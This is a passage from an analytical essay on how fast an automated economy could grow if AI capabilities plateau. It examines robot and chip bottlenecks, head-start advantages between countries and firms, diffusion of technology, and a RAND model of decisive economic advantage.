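| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold | 16 months |

In the most comparable cases, the shock multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. If the same happened with robots, the mature types would double every 10 to 16 months and four-legged ones every 5 to 8 months.

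These surges took place in economies that already had the steel, the power and often the buildings. American car makers, for example, converted their own plants to make military vehicles. The surges therefore support the part of the 71-industry model in which machinery doubles within months, but they provide almost no evidence about how fast a country could double its electricity supply. Building the synthetic rubber industry was closer to starting from scratch, and it took four years despite massive government funding and wartime urgency.

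New robot plants would also take time to build. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if budgets are unlimited, though ten to twelve is usual. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more. Converting an old plant is quicker, and Ford switched a large one in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

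The effective delay is only about half the construction time, so Chinese building times fit the half-year column of the table above, or a slightly faster one. Two-year Western projects fit the one-year column, where the first doubling takes five and a half to seven years. Converting car plants would narrow the gap for robots but not for power stations, which take longer to build.

The robot industry needed would be a manageable size. Making ten million humanoid robots a year would take about 20 plants as large as Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 people to build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

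Parts are a tighter limit, especially precision reducers. Motors spin fast with little force, so each major joint of a robot needs one of these compact gearboxes to trade speed for strength. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. If robot makers bought the entire current supply, they could build about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the output of 2025. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers each, which would cut that number to about a third. Reducers are far easier to mass-produce than chips, though, because they need accuracy only in micrometres and no clean rooms. Cameras, bearings and batteries are already abundant.

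If the surge in demand comes at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think that making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would need unusually good luck. Production of four-legged robots might reach 8 to 15 million a year, and production of drones, which small workshops can assemble, could pass 100 million.

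These figures only partly support the 71-industry model's 20 million robots after four years. The total would be about 20 million if production reached ten million a year after three years and doubled once more during the fourth. But that growth is at the top of the plausible range, and the total counts the whole world's output, whereas the model covers only the United States. At the clearly achievable rates, the world would have perhaps 3 to 6 million robots after four years.

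Still, fewer robots might be enough. A robot that runs around the clock works more than four times as many hours as a full-time employee, so five million robots could supply the hours of over 20 million people, about as many as work in American manufacturing and construction together. A shortage of robots would delay the night shifts by a year or two, but it probably wouldn't determine when the electricity supply doubles.

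### Chips

Advanced chips are the bottleneck that the input-output tables are most likely to miss. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review notes that chip plants can cost billions of dollars and take several years to build, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90% of advanced chips in 2024. According to *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, only the Dutch firm ASML supplies the lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and each machine costs about $300 million and weighs about 180 tons. The essay also argues that intelligence can't replace trial production, because thousands of process steps interact in ways that nobody fully understands, and engineers have to run real wafers to find out why chips fail.

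Readers raised this problem under the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. One had long thought that doubling the output of leading chips every year might be the main obstacle to doubling everything else, though probably not enough to prevent a fairly fast industrial explosion. Binder replied that chips are a small share of total capital, and that an industry with long lead times can compensate by starting more plants at once. The reader wasn't persuaded, because the dispute was about whether extra spending can speed up such a complex industry. The reader added that even if chips weren't the limit at the first doubling, they might become it later, say after the fourth. Another participant suggested that only the most advanced chips would be hard to scale, and that older designs could fill part of the gap.

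Binder's reply works better for later growth than for the early years. Starting ten chip plants at once gives ten times the output when they open, but spending in the first year would produce few extra chips in the second. At the central estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, one server with eight chips can run about 30 robots continuously. The first doubling, with twenty million robots, would therefore need a little over five million chips. The industry already makes AI chips by the million, so existing plants could supply that, although AI office workers would compete for the same chips. If each robot needed a hundred times more computing, the figure would be over 500 million, and chip plants would limit the speed of the whole build-out.

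### Power lines, permits and unreliable robots

The 71-industry model treats electricity as a single good that is available everywhere, but a factory needs a grid connection, a transformer and often a new power line. Delayed grid connections and scarce power equipment are already among the limits on data centre growth, according to Asianet Newsable's November 2026 report on the International Energy Agency's latest *World Energy Outlook*.

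Some of this is the ordinary shortage of capital goods that the model includes, since factories can make more transformers. The wait for a grid connection is different because it depends on planning and access to other people's land. A builder can avoid part of that wait by putting a power station beside the factory, but would still face the shortage of generators and would have to build where there is fuel or sunshine.

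Electricity is one of several bottlenecks. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that if energy were completely free, the maximum growth rate with improved production methods would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because steel and machine tools would become the limit. Builders who got permission to expand one sector would therefore soon need permission to expand the next.

Permits delay the first doubling more than the later ones, because a company can apply for its next ten sites while it builds on the first. A two-year approval process therefore needn't add two years to every doubling. Binder argues that regulation can't stop the build-out for long because construction would move to a more permissive state or country. That may be true over decades, but moving takes time, and a two-year dispute about power lines can make a five-year forecast badly wrong. A government that feared a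 rival could suspend most of these rules, as governments have done in wartime.

Today's robots are less capable than those assumed in the models. They can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but Denain and Rivière observe that most humanoids can't yet do much useful work. Factories also need very high reliability. If a product takes 100 steps to make and a robot gets each step right 99% of the time, only 37% of the products come out without a mistake. If the robot gets each step right 99.9% of the time, 90% do.

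AI as capable as a skilled worker would notice and correct many of those mistakes, and full automation by definition means the control problem is solved, but joints would still wear out and fingers would still break. If robots broke down so often that each hour of work cost several times more, steady growth would fall by less than half, since even a tenfold rise in the cost of all labour cuts the wartime rate only from 0.79 to 0.46. Growth would slow more in the early years, because the first robots built would have to replace broken ones instead of staffing new plants.

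### A range in years

The best starting point is the middle of the table, where half of output is reinvested and the delay is half a year. Electricity then doubles for the first time after 4.3 years and for the second after 6.6, assuming a mature robot industry from the first day. Building the first factories and expanding the supply of reducers would take a year or two, but human workers could cover part of the gap, so it seems fair to add about one year. The first doubling would then come between five and six years after AI can do all the work, and the second at around eight.

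A government might do better, doubling output in four years and quadrupling it in six, if it reinvested most of its output, built at Chinese speed, and had already shifted its economy towards machinery and power before full automation arrived. With Western construction times, 30% reinvestment and a slow start, output would double in about eight years and quadruple in roughly twelve. Switching to solar power and batteries would delay both doublings. Better production methods would bring both forward, the second more than the first, because new designs help only once somebody has built them.

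A reasonable range is four to eight years for the first doubling and another two to four for the second. The main reason it could take much longer is that AI workers might need far more computing than the central estimate, in which case the build-out would have to wait for new chip plants.

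## How large a gap does a head start produce?

Suppose two countries have equal output and each doubles it every year once automated growth is under way, but one begins two years before the other. Binder points out that the first country's output is already four times as large when the second begins. Both then grow at the same rate, so the ratio stays at four.

For a head start of L years and a doubling time of T years, the ratio is 2^(L/T):

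| Head start | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every year | Doubling every 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 years | 1,024 | 32 | 5.7 |

For a given head start, halving the doubling time squares the ratio between the leader's size and the rival's, so the value of a head start depends heavily on how fast everyone is growing. While both grow at the same rate, the ratio stays constant but the absolute gap widens. A leader with four million robots against a rival's one million will later have 400 million against 100 million.

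A head start multiplies the leader's starting size relative to everyone else's. The United States produces a quarter of world output, or a third as much as everyone else combined. If its output doubled every year for two years while everyone else's stayed flat, it would produce 57% of the total. If doubling took two and a half years, it would need a four-year head start to match everyone else combined.

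The formula also assumes both economies are already growing at full speed, which they wouldn't be at first. If the first doubling takes five and a half years and the second is complete at year eight, a leader with a two-year head start has quadrupled its output by then, while its rival has slightly more than doubled its own. The lead is then about 1.7 to 1, so a head start gives little advantage for most of the first decade.

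A country can also buy the equivalent of a head start. In the seed model of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, investing ten times as much at the outset has the same effect as starting about four years earlier (at a growth rate of 0.56 a year), as long as there are enough machine tools to buy and builders to hire.

### When one side reinvests more

A gap keeps widening if one country grows faster than the other, most simply because it reinvests a larger share of its output. If the growth rates differ by d a year, two economies that start equal reach a size ratio of R after ln(R)/d years. The table is based on Binder's maximum growth rate of 0.59 a year, which allows for wartime shifts and construction delays, and on the assumption that growth is proportional to the share of output reinvested after replacing worn-out machines.

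| Leader reinvests | Follower reinvests | Years to a ratio of 3 | Years to 10 | Years to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 3.7 | 7.8 | 15.6 |
| 70% | 30% | 4.7 | 9.8 | 19.5 |
| 70% | 50% | 9.3 | 19.5 | 39 |

These times are slightly too short, because construction delays slow a fast-growing economy more than a slow-growing one. They also leave out the build-out, when a shortage of machinery limits what extra saving can achieve. In Binder's 71-industry model with half-year delays, a country that reinvests half its output quadruples its electricity supply after 6.6 years. By then, a country that reinvests 30% has multiplied its supply by roughly 2.6, so the leader's supply is only about one and a half times as large.

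A follower can also end this kind of divergence by reinvesting more. If it raised its reinvestment from half to all after three years, the ratio would stop growing at about 2.4. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* argues that competition would push all countries to invest heavily, since any country that didn't would fall far behind within a few years.

Some rivals might not follow. A reader of that post asked who would buy all the output of an economy that doubled every month, and whether growth would slow once people had what they wanted. Another replied that arms races have no upper limit on cost. If both are right, a government preparing for conflict would keep reinvesting after a richer, more relaxed rival had turned to consumption. But the rival would fall behind tenfold only if it stayed relaxed for most of a decade.

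### Growth that speeds up with size

The gap can widen without any difference in policy if larger economies grow faster. Economists call growth superexponential when the growth rate itself keeps rising. In the simplest version the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, and output follows

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is output at the start and k is a constant. As the denominator approaches zero, output goes to infinity at a definite date.

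Take two economies of sizes 60 and 40 that don't trade with each other, and choose k so that the larger one diverges in year 30.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio | Growth rate of the larger, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | 3% |
| 20 | 180 | 72 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 27 | 600 | 100 | 6 | 33% |
| 29 | 1,800 | 112.5 | 16 | 100% |

The smaller economy follows exactly the same path as the larger one, always 15 years behind. It reaches a size of 60 in year 15 and 180 in year 35. The ratio between the two economies' sizes rises because 15 years of growth multiplies an economy by more as growth gets faster, but the change is not dramatic for most of the period.

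No real economy reaches infinite size. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption, and that friction in finite systems usually bends the curve into an S shape long before the infinite point. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies one such limit for self-improving AI. Each round of improvement takes some minimum time, so growth settles into a very fast exponential. The same should hold for factories. Once both economies reach their maximum growth rate, the ratio of their sizes stops rising, at a level set by the delay between them and the shortest doubling time.

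### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson argues in an essay for Forethought that accelerating growth could leave one country with over 99% of world output. He expects growth to accelerate once factories can build their own workers. In one example, the leader's economy is 50% larger than its rival's and both grow at 3% a year, so the leader is about 14 years ahead. If both later speed up to doubling every two years and the leader is still 14 years ahead, its economy will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large.

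The 14-year figure is based on today's slow growth, and a plateau makes it doubtful. If human-level AI reached both countries at the same time and soon made both economies double every year, the one that was 50% larger would be only seven months ahead. If their doubling time then fell to six months, the ratio of their sizes would rise from 1.5 to about 2.2. A difference in size amounts to a long head start only if growth accelerates gradually from its present rate and each economy's growth rate depends on its own size.

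Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so the largest bloc grows fastest. If the United States had 25% of world output and did not trade with other countries, the rest of the world would outgrow it by trading among themselves. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

To show that one country could come to produce more than half of world output, Davidson points out that Britain's share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would have about 73%. The same increase would give China two-thirds. The precedent is rather weak, because Britain took four centuries, part of the rise came before steam-powered factories, and a share of 1% is much easier to multiply than a share of 25%. The lead in AI that was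 supposed to cause the rise also wouldn't last once AI capabilities plateaued, so a country would have to get past half through an early start or heavier investment.

A bloc could reach a majority of world output more easily than a single country could, since the United States and its allies already produce just over half. But a bare majority determines only which side pulls ahead, and its lead could grow extremely slowly. If output doubled every year on both sides, a bloc with 50.5% of the total would be about ten days ahead of the rest.

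Outgrowing others means refusing some trade with them, but no country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines a United States with more than half of world output that suddenly stops trading. Output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level, but the American share stays above half, so the country is still on course to outgrow the rest. At one doubling a year, it would regain its old output in about 19 months. It might avoid this loss, because threatening to leave could win it a favourable trade deal. Or it could withdraw gradually and only grow more slowly for a while, which Davidson finds especially plausible.

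The example depends on both sides losing the same proportion of their output. If a leader with 60% of total output fell to a third of its previous level while the other side, with 40%, fell only to half, the two would end up level. Equal losses are hard to count on when a few firms in particular countries control essential steps in chip production. An American bloc that excluded the Netherlands, for example, would lack lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML and would have to rediscover how to make them before it could expand advanced chip production.

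Members of a winning bloc might also fear that some of them would later form a smaller bloc and outgrow the rest. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy. Fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer not to form the first bloc.

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models this problem formally. When members have roughly equal power and a majority can expel the rest, only coalitions of size 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on can rule. A group of three holds together because if two members expelled the third, one of them could then expel the other. A group of five doesn't, because three members could safely expel the other two.

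By the same rule, a bloc of 51 people would be unstable, since 31 of them could form a stable one. A bloc of 63 would be stable. The fear of setting a precedent might therefore make the winning bloc somewhat larger instead of preventing it from forming.

The result changes if one member is far stronger than the others, as the United States is in the bloc that Davidson describes. It produces about half of the bloc's output, so it would nearly be able to outgrow its allies, and they would have good reason to demand guarantees first. Davidson suggests that AI might make such guarantees enforceable, that a shared ideology might hold the bloc together, or that some countries would take the risk. This risk is smaller for a single country because its government can stop half of its economy from breaking away. Davidson is less sure how to answer the objection that followers could copy the leader's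 technology.

### What a plateau allows

An automated economy grows at a constant rate if its technology is fixed. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) finds that growth speeds up if technology keeps improving, because each machine can then build more machines per year.

A scarce natural resource such as land slows growth in both cases. Output levels off if technology is fixed and grows exponentially if technology improves. If land earns 5% of all income, output in Trammell and Korinek's model grows 20 times as fast as technology improves, so a 1% annual improvement in technology would raise output by 20% a year.

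Limits on land would therefore reduce a lead as well as slow growth. A two-year head start produces a fourfold gap when economies double every year, but only about a 1.5-fold gap when they grow at 20% a year. If output levels off, the follower eventually catches up. Output may not level off for a long time, since people use less than one five-thousandth as much energy as sunlight delivers to the Earth's surface. The economy could double about 12 times before its energy use matched that supply.

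If AI ability levels off and all other technology stays as it is, growth is at best exponential, and a head start gives a fixed ratio between the leader's output and the follower's. But production methods can improve even if nobody becomes smarter. Manufacturers usually find cheaper ways to make a product as they make more of it, a pattern called a learning curve. Davidson and Hadshar use learning curves to estimate how fast growth might speed up. If robots and factories become twice as easy to make, the growth rate doubles.

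According to *The Industrial Explosion*, production across the whole economy has had to double about three times for costs to halve. The range is 1 to 2.5 doublings for hardware and 2 to 10 for energy. Computer chips are an exception, needing only a fifth of a doubling. One investment firm puts the figure for robots at one doubling but doesn't publish its data. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

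The 60-and-40 example above assumed one doubling, the fastest case in this range. If it takes n doublings, capital K grows from its starting value K0 and starting growth rate g0 according to

K = K0/(1 − g0t/n)^n

With n at 3, and a larger economy that starts out doubling every year and is 50% bigger than its rival, the results are much less dramatic:

| Growth of the larger economy so far | Its doubling time | Years elapsed | Ratio |
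|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 0 | 1.5 |
| 8-fold | 6 months | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 64-fold | 3 months | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 512-fold | 6 weeks | 3.8 | 10 |

The leader has to grow more than five-hundredfold to become ten times as large as its rival. Even this overstates the leader's advantage, because factories take time to build. If every new machine took six months to come into service, the same improvement in productivity would reduce the doubling time only to about three and a half months, and the leader would be closer to four times as large as its rival. The calculation also assumes that each country learns only from its own production.

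Growth can also accelerate without new inventions. The first country to redesign its production for machines, as in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, would pull ahead until its rivals redesigned theirs too.

A bigger acceleration would have to come from research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* that growth becomes explosive if two feedback loops together overcome the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find. In one loop, progress in each field of research helps the others. In the other, higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years.

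That date doesn't carry over to a plateau, where software research no longer produces smarter AI, but the economic loop would remain. Binder expects the assumption of frozen technology to fail within a few doublings, because by then AI workers would vastly outnumber human ones. Growth would therefore probably accelerate for a while after AI levelled off, perhaps from one doubling a year to one every four to eight months, until construction times limited it. At those speeds, a two-year head start would produce a gap of between 8 and 64 times. That is far more than the effect of a larger initial size, since two countries that started together, one of them 50% larger, would end up with a ratio between about 1.8 and 3.4.

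### Making a lead permanent in space

Even a very large lead disappears once the leader runs out of room to grow, unless it has already claimed most of the resources in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so no one could overtake whoever controlled most of the rest. In Davidson's example, a country with 90% of world output makes its temporary advantage last by taking the resources of the solar system.

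It is less clear that space could create a lead. A country with 60% of output might get only 60% of the new resources, especially if others saw what was at stake. The EA Forum essay *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that the first mover would get much more. It considers a Dyson swarm, many solar collectors orbiting the Sun, in which the first collectors power the mining and manufacture of the next. In its model, an actor with a small head start has about five times as much energy as its rival after about 36 years. An actor that started four years late would have to invest about 80 times as much to catch up, or $40 billion instead of $500 million. The first mover could also build closer to the Sun and shade its rivals' collectors.

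These numbers follow from an assumed growth curve for an industry that doesn't exist, and the author calls the construction time a subjective opinion. One commenter compared today's work on space manufacturing to a medieval blacksmith facing a modern battery factory. Another argued that everyone with the necessary technology would start at once, because even a year's delay would be such a disadvantage. Davidson commented that Earth probably has enough room for growth to decide the outcome before space becomes important.

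The law offers little protection in the meantime. According to The Space Review, there is no consensus on how the principles of the Outer Space Treaty apply to mining, and the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed their own laws on it. The Belfer Center's *New Space Race* observes that reaching places such as the Moon's south pole first can bring influence over later access and the use of resources. But influence over a few valuable sites falls far short of control of the Sun's energy. Space would probably come too late to help a leader trying to stop a rival's AI programme within a decade or two.

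### One company against the world

Davidson calculates that a company with $1 trillion of physical capital could outgrow the rest of the world during a nine-month monopoly on the best AI if its capital doubled every month. It would end with $512 trillion, compared with $400 trillion for everyone else.

Monthly doubling is far faster than current production methods allow. At one doubling a year, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months and would need 8.6 years to reach $400 trillion. Redesigned factories that doubled every four to eight months would still need three to six years, even if the rest of the world built nothing in that time. The estimate of the world's capital is rough, but halving it would remove only one of the doublings needed.

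Davidson thinks the company would probably fail, but later became somewhat more optimistic because it should be judged by the AI it would have after an intelligence explosion. A plateau rules out such an explosion and makes the monopoly harder to keep, since rivals soon have AI that is just as good. The company would have to hold them back in some other way. Davidson's suggestions include buying most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules and sabotaging competitors.

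The company's best resource might be its revenue. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that the loop from better AI to higher income to more computing power can run inside one firm, and that this is already happening. If AI intelligence plateaued, the extra chips would let the company run more AI workers but not smarter ones, and it could sell their labour to pay for robots and factories. But it would have to compete on price with every other owner of equally good AI, which would leave it much less profit to reinvest.

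## Would copying and trade close the gap?

A head start counts for less if followers can learn from the leader by copying, buying, hiring or stealing. This spread of technology, called diffusion, helped several countries grow much faster than the leaders in the twentieth century, because adopting a known method is easier than inventing one. Figures reproduced by Forethought show that by 2022 Japan and South Korea had come most of the way to American output per person, and China had reached roughly a third of it. *The Global Diffusion of Ideas* notes that several economists have argued that growth models can't explain basic facts about development unless they include the spread of knowledge across borders.

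Besides copying, these countries caught up because they started with few machines per worker, so each new machine added a lot to output and investment earned high returns. Full automation would remove this advantage. In the Forethought interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, the economist Phil Trammell discusses the possible end of catch-up growth. It might end because an automated factory comes with its own workforce, so it earns about the same return in a country with many factories as in a country with few. A follower that copied every method would then grow only as fast as the leader, so the lead would stop widening but wouldn't shrink.

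### Knowing a method and using it

The longer historical record is less encouraging for followers. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (Comin and Mestieri, 2022) reports that the ratio of average income in Western countries to average income elsewhere rose from 1.9 in 1820 to 7.2 in 2000. Over the same period, new technologies reached poor countries sooner and sooner. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that steamships took 131 years to reach Indonesia after their first use in England, while the personal computer reached Vietnam in 11. But the gap in how widely countries used each technology grew, and this could explain up to 80% of the divergence in incomes.

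The US Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution and finds clear national leaders in AI investment, performance and adoption. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) models how far poor countries might fall behind. Low wages are one reason they might automate later. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle if it replaces a $65,000 worker, but loses money in Lilongwe, where the worker costs $2,000. If the cost of automation halves every three years, a country where robots cost ten times as much relative to wages will automate about ten years later.

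Growth of 18% a year, the essay's figure for full automation, multiplies an economy about fivefold in ten years. In the essay's central scenario, a ten-year delay leaves poor countries with about a fifth of the income they would have had if they had automated at once. The gap remains if growth then stays high everywhere, but it closes if the boost from AI fades, because poor countries still get their boost after it has faded in the countries that automated first.

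This is more relevant to Mali than to China, which already has many industrial robots and the engineers to install more. Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, similarly warn that labour-saving AI could reverse what developing countries have gained from joining the world economy. If automation spread slowly to poor countries, fewer countries would be able to balance against a leader, but the leader's main industrial rivals would probably adopt automation much sooner.

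### The leader's own companies

In the essay on outgrowing the world, Davidson expects a lot of diffusion even if one country has much better AI than the rest. AI can supply expertise, but expertise is most valuable when there are factories, workers and materials to direct, and most of these are outside any one country. For example, German workers might use American AI to learn how to make advanced robots in existing German factories. Those robots would build the next generation, also in Germany, so the new industry would be spread across the world from the start.

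The American government could forbid such sales, but American AI companies would then lose a large part of their revenue, and their customers might switch to Chinese AI. Davidson adds that if several AI companies compete, the German owners might keep most of the profit. This is even more likely at a plateau, since every seller offers AI of about the same quality.

A country doesn't necessarily control the factories on its soil. In a 2025 exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo pointed out that European colonisers built railways, mines and factories in Africa and India without making those places powerful. Davidson replied that governments can tax what companies produce in their territory. The colonial comparison seems weak for a country like Germany, which could also seize the factories in a crisis and run them with AI as good as the owner's.

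Stopping diffusion would take a large government effort. Rivals can buy a robot and take it apart, or pay for access to an AI model and train their own on its answers. Davidson notes that even a graph of performance, published when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, made similar systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving American training techniques.

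A government trying to stop copying and trade from closing the gap would have to block many sales that make its own country richer. Davidson thinks an American-led bloc is the most likely to do this, by extending its existing controls on chip exports to hold back authoritarian rivals. A small group that had seized power might also block such sales. Davidson is less certain about how strong diffusion would be than about any other part of the argument.

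### Can copying keep up?

Kokotajlo's 2019 essay argued that diffusion would be too slow to matter. If technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, leaks and spying would speed up much less, because people and institutions would still work at human speed. Kokotajlo noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Investors also would not demand profits 100 times sooner, so a leading AI project could survive for years without selling its best ideas.

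Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out plans and expertise. Kokotajlo explained this by saying that secrets leak far more from a whole economy than from an AI project. That supports the case for a secretive AI company but weakens the case for winning by scale, since a lead in scale is spread over a whole economy.

In 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, writing "My original argument was wrong." He had mistakenly treated a lead measured in ideas as a lead measured in time. If a leader has 300 secret ideas and its rival gains 100 new ideas a year, the rival is three years behind. If research everywhere speeds up tenfold, the same 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months.

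Kokotajlo compares the race to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the delay stays at three seconds. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, the delay shrinks. The wind stands for public discoveries, which everyone can use at once. In a fast-moving world, a project that makes only a small part of the world's discoveries would therefore struggle to keep even its initial lead. Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in past technological revolutions, but was much less confident in the reasoning.

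Spillovers to rivals matter less for factories than for ideas, because a discovery can help both sides at once, while a steelworks produces steel only for its owner or its owner's customers. If two countries use the same methods and reinvest the same share of output, the follower stays the same number of years behind.

By 2025 Kokotajlo had returned to the human-speed argument in a different form. He argued that if one country were advancing 100 times faster than normal, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take apart its products and learn to make them, and by then the products would be obsolete. Davidson objected that AI should speed up copying as much as invention, since someone copying a product starts with extra clues, such as the product itself.

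They were imagining different situations. Kokotajlo had in mind a country with superintelligent AI facing rivals without it, and agreed that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if the rivals had an equally good AI workforce. Kokotajlo also accepted that if AI stopped improving and the industrial explosion then took many years, countries that had fallen behind might nearly catch up, though they would be worse off than when they started. Kokotajlo doesn't expect AI to stop improving or the explosion to take that long. But a plateau assumes that AI stops improving, and a build-out in which output takes four to eight years to double for the first time is consistent with an explosion that takes many years.

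One of Kokotajlo's points still holds at a plateau. If AI runs a factory, a rival may find no employees to bribe or hire away. This matters most for knowledge that a finished product doesn't reveal, such as how a chip plant keeps its failure rate low. Davidson doubts that spying and hacking account for much diffusion anyway. Specialised suppliers also have bargaining power. Davidson argued that a firm like ASML could refuse to give the leader most of its profits and wait a few months for a rival's AI to become good enough. At a plateau, the firm would hardly have to wait.

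### RAND's model

The debate so far leaves open whether diffusion is stronger than the forces that widen a lead. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models both. A country has a decisive economic advantage when its lead reinforces itself through AI, the use of AI in the economy, and investment, faster than the follower can respond. The term describes how the lead is changing, so a country can have a large lead without a decisive economic advantage, or begin to gain one while its lead is small.

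The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks several gaps between them:

- x is the gap in the quality of technology.
- z is the gap in deployment, meaning how much AI labour each economy uses.
- h is the gap in hardware, such as chips, data centres and the energy to run them.
- y is the resulting gap in income per person.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. Zero therefore means equality, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Three equations give the yearly change in the gaps:

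dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The technology gap changes because one bloc has a temporary head start (φ), existing gaps shrink or widen on their own (λx), and using AI teaches a bloc how to improve it (β). The min appears because a bloc can't learn from AI it lacks the hardware to run.

The deployment gap has its own head start (ξ) and tends to close (λz). Better technology encourages wider use (ρ), and a hardware shortage limits it (τ). In the last equation, the richer bloc can buy more hardware (μ), while the hardware gap otherwise tends to close (λh). The head starts last between three months and two years and then fade.

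If λ is negative, a gap closes by itself. At −0.14, the gap halves about every five years. If λx is positive, better technology speeds up its own improvement, as in an intelligence explosion, and the gap keeps growing. A plateau rules this out for AI, but Sytsma finds two ways the gap can grow even when λx is negative.

When hardware is plentiful, the gap grows if

βρ > λxλz

A lead in technology results in wider use (ρ), and wider use improves the technology (β). The left side measures the strength of this loop, which Sytsma calls the development flywheel, and the right side measures how quickly the two gaps would close without it.

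When hardware is scarce, a bloc can't use more AI than it has hardware to run. If capital also adjusts quickly, the condition becomes

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

The loop now passes through income. Better technology makes the leader richer, the leader spends the money on hardware, and using the hardware improves the technology. μ also appears on the right because a hardware lead raises income by itself, and that income covers part of the lead's upkeep. Slower investment delays the widening of the gap but doesn't prevent it.

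Sytsma illustrates the model with several sets of parameters. In the development flywheel set, all three λs are −0.2, β and ρ are 0.9, and μ is 0.1. The "scaling wall" set has λs of −0.25, with β at 0.05, ρ at 0.1 and μ at 0.01. A third set, called the stable gap, has λs of −0.15, with β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and μ at 0.05. Putting these values into the inequalities gives:

| Parameter set | Plentiful hardware: βρ and λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ and λx(λh + μ) | What happens to the gap |
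|---|---|---|---|
| Development flywheel | 0.81 > 0.04 | 0.09 > 0.02 | Grows in both cases |
| Stable gap | 0.08 > 0.0225 | 0.01 < 0.015 | Grows until hardware is scarce, then slowly shrinks |
| Scaling wall | 0.005 < 0.0625 | 0.0005 < 0.06 | Shrinks in both cases |

The gap widens in the flywheel scenario and narrows in the scaling wall scenario, as in Sytsma's own simulations. The stable gap scenario is the most interesting for a contest of scale, because there a hardware shortage turns a growing lead into a shrinking one.

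Scarcity also slows the flywheel. The logarithm of the gap grows exponentially at a rate of 0.70 a year with plentiful hardware, but at 0.15 with scarce hardware. At the slower rate, a lead of 1.65 to 1 takes about 14 years to become 100 to 1. By the end, the leader's growth rate has to exceed the follower's by about 0.71 a year. Binder's maximum growth rate for today's production methods, with wartime shifts and construction delays, is 0.59. So the last part of the increase would be impossible without better methods, even if the follower didn't grow at all.

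### What the simulations found

Most of the parameters are unknown, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, each for 20 simulated years. The runs covered four lengths of head start, from 3 to 24 months, with capital adjusting either quickly or slowly.

The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's in 2,024 runs, about half of the total. That requires the leader to outgrow the follower by about 26 percentage points a year for 20 years. The gap tended to close in 21% of runs. In the remaining 28% it tended to grow, but so slowly that the leader was only about 30% richer on average after 20 years.

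A longer head start made a hundredfold gap more common. With fast capital, the share of runs that reached it rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one. But the share of runs in which the gap tended to close stayed near 20%, because the length of the head start doesn't appear in either of the inequalities that determine whether the gap grows. A longer head start only makes a growing gap become large sooner.

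Nearly all the hundredfold gaps came from self-reinforcing technology. Of the 2,024 runs that reached such a gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. In another 80, the gap came from reinvesting income in hardware, and in 2 it came from the development flywheel alone. The flywheel rarely produces such a gap by itself because growing deployment soon runs short of hardware.

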